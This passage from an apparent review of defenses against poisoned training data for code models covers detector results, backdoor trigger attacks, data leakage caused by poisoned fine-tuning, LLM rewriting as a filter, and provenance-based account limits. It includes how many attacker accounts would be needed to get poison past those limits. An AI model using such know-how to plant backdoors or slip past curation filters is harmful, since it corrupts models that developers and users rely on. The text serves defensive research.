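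Detectors do better when there is a trigger to find. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks on models that write descriptions of code, combining three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates. Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded every time. For six of them, the usual settings of the spectral signature method were not the best, and better settings lowered the success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points, in one case from 100% to 4.29%.

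These figures come from favorable conditions. The researchers chose the best settings by retraining the model and measuring whether the backdoor still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. A real defender doesn't know it, and no single setting was best for every attack. Each setting also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so if 0.1% of a corpus were poisoned, at least 99% of the removed examples would be clean.

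*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) describes CodeGarrison, a classifier trained on examples of poisoned and clean code. It was right 93.5% of the time on attacks like those in its training data. The researchers then left each of the four attack techniques out of training in turn and tested the classifier on the missing one. Accuracy stayed above 92% for three of them but fell to 60.9% for the fourth, which often produces long or meaningless variable names that a person would find suspicious. All four techniques rename things or add unused code without changing what the program does, so the results do not show whether CodeGarrison could find faulty logic.

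Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones in data for fine-tuning on mathematics. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed. In a separate experiment, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions that one model revealed almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%.

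Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors, each on the instructions, on the responses and on both together. Five of the nine combinations found no poisoned examples. The best one found 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were benign. A language model that judged the examples on criteria such as safety and relevance found 4% of the poisoned ones. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than if it had picked them at random.

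The judge failed because each poisoned example was an ordinary exchange about mathematics with nothing wrong in it, and only the effect of many such examples on the model was harmful. With faulty code, a careful reader can in principle find the error in a single file, so the result is more relevant to attacks like TrojanPuzzle, in which no planted file contains the complete insecure code.

The spectral signature method would also be hard to apply to pretraining, since it requires a model trained on the suspect data. A curator could train a small model on part of the corpus, but the published tests used data with at least 1% poison. With a few hundred poisoned files among billions, the largest differences between files would probably reflect programming language or subject rather than poisoning.

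### Rewriting the data

Some developers have a language model rewrite training code instead of only filtering it. SwallowCode's developers compared the two approaches by continuing to train Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. Filtering by a language model's quality scores raised HumanEval scores by less than one point over the linter. Rewriting in a standard style then added 7–9 points. A second round, in which the model supplied missing dependencies and replaced slow algorithms, added another 5–6.

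Rewriting took 1.22 times as much computation as scoring, but the developers scored every file with a 70-billion-parameter model. A small trained scorer like Stack-Edu's would need far less computation, so for a developer who already runs one, the ratio would be much higher.

The Olmo 3 paper describes CraneCode, a Python dataset of 18.8 billion tokens made with the same recipe but under a more permissive license. In a short training experiment with 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, a model's HumanEval score rose by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for SwallowCode. With 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode, it rose by 13.5 points. These gains are relative to the model's score before the experiment, so they include the benefit of training on more code of any kind. CraneCode still made up a tenth of the data in Olmo 3's later training stage.

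These results support rewriting as a way to make better training data, but the evidence that it removes poison comes from the prose test mentioned earlier. In that test, Graf and colleagues took web pages that had passed the filters in their HALFLIFE study, added four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What they looked for afterward | Documents that still had it |
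|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a cue | The cue and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a cue | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a cue | The cue | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a cue | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims favoring one company over another | The claim | 65.3% |

This rewriting would probably remove a backdoor with a rare cue, but one whose cue is ordinary text might survive, since a faithful paraphrase can preserve the cue.

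A bug in a program is more like a planted claim than like gibberish. The first round of rewriting for SwallowCode adds descriptions, type information and better names without changing what a program does, so a faulty function would keep its fault and gain better documentation. In the second round, the model may change how the program works, so it could repair the fault, keep it, or describe the faulty behavior as intended. The developers warn that insecure patterns from public code may remain in the dataset.

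Rewriting can also make a quality score less informative. The files rewritten for *CodeAlchemy* ended up with similar scores whatever they had scored before, so a filter that runs after rewriting has little basis for choosing between them. It is better to check the files first. For SwallowCode, running the syntax check and linter before the first round of rewriting also raised benchmark scores by 0.4–2.1 points over rewriting alone.

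The paired audit could also measure whether rewriting makes faulty code look better without fixing it. The curator would pass the faulty functions through the rewriting model and run the tests again. If the model repaired 60% of them, for example, the other 40% would reach the training set looking as polished as sound code. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The rewriting model also processes every file, including any text an attacker has written to influence it, whereas an annotator reads only a sample.

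### Where the code came from

Provenance checks use information about a file's source, such as who published it and when, so they can work on files whose content looks fine. For instance, Zhang and colleagues traced Poison Fountain's output through crawl records instead of comparing files with known samples, because the output rarely repeats.

Online communities that discuss poisoning tools can help curators find sites to block. Zhang and colleagues found eight web addresses where people had disclosed that a tool was running, and Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents of output from three of them. But it also held 4,353 documents from two sites that no post in the study had disclosed, both run by the developer of the crawler tarpit Iocaine. Blocking only the disclosed addresses would have removed about 11% of all these documents. A curator who looked up the developers of known tools would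 have caught more.

A source's history may also reveal signs of poisoning. For web pages, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They did not test either idea. A code curator could similarly look for accounts that suddenly publish hundreds of repositories, or for old projects that change owners. Datasets that keep only one snapshot of each repository, like The Stack, lack some of the information needed for these checks.

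Limiting how many files each account can contribute would make an attack harder even if the curator can't recognize poisoned files. Suppose an attacker needs 250 files in the training set and the limit is 10 per account. If the curator applies the limit after the quality filter, the attacker needs 25 accounts, because each account can keep publishing files until 10 pass. If the curator applies it before a filter that keeps 10% of files, each account gets one file through on average, so the attacker needs 250 accounts. If the poisoned files have an acceptance ratio of 2.2, the attacker needs about 115.

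Such a limit would cut most of the files from large honest projects, so the curator would probably have to apply it only to accounts without much history. It would also be a weaker defense if attackers can easily open new accounts.

Records of where each file came from are also useful after an attack. If somebody discovers one poisoned repository, the developer can find everything else from the same account and work out which models trained on it. He et al. describe provenance as an open research need, partly because nobody can reliably trace a model's output to the data behind it when the sources are undisclosed.

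The main objection to strict provenance rules is that they exclude new and obscure authors, most of whom are honest. A student's first project has no history, and neither does the only program written for a new scientific instrument. A scientist whose untidy but correct script scores poorly on a quality filter might now be penalized for provenance as well. Yet a patient attacker can build a respectable history or take over someone else's account.

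The loss would be greatest for less common programming languages. Graf and colleagues note that poison can more easily make up a large share of the text in human languages that have little material online, and the same is probably true of programming languages. Rare languages therefore need protection most, but a strict rule could leave too little of their code to train on.

A curator can reduce this problem by using provenance to decide which files to check more carefully instead of which to discard. If 5% of files came from accounts with little history, for example, running tests and a strong language model on those files alone would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to check everything. This would still miss faults in files from trusted sources, such as the backup program if an experienced programmer had copied it from an old tutorial.
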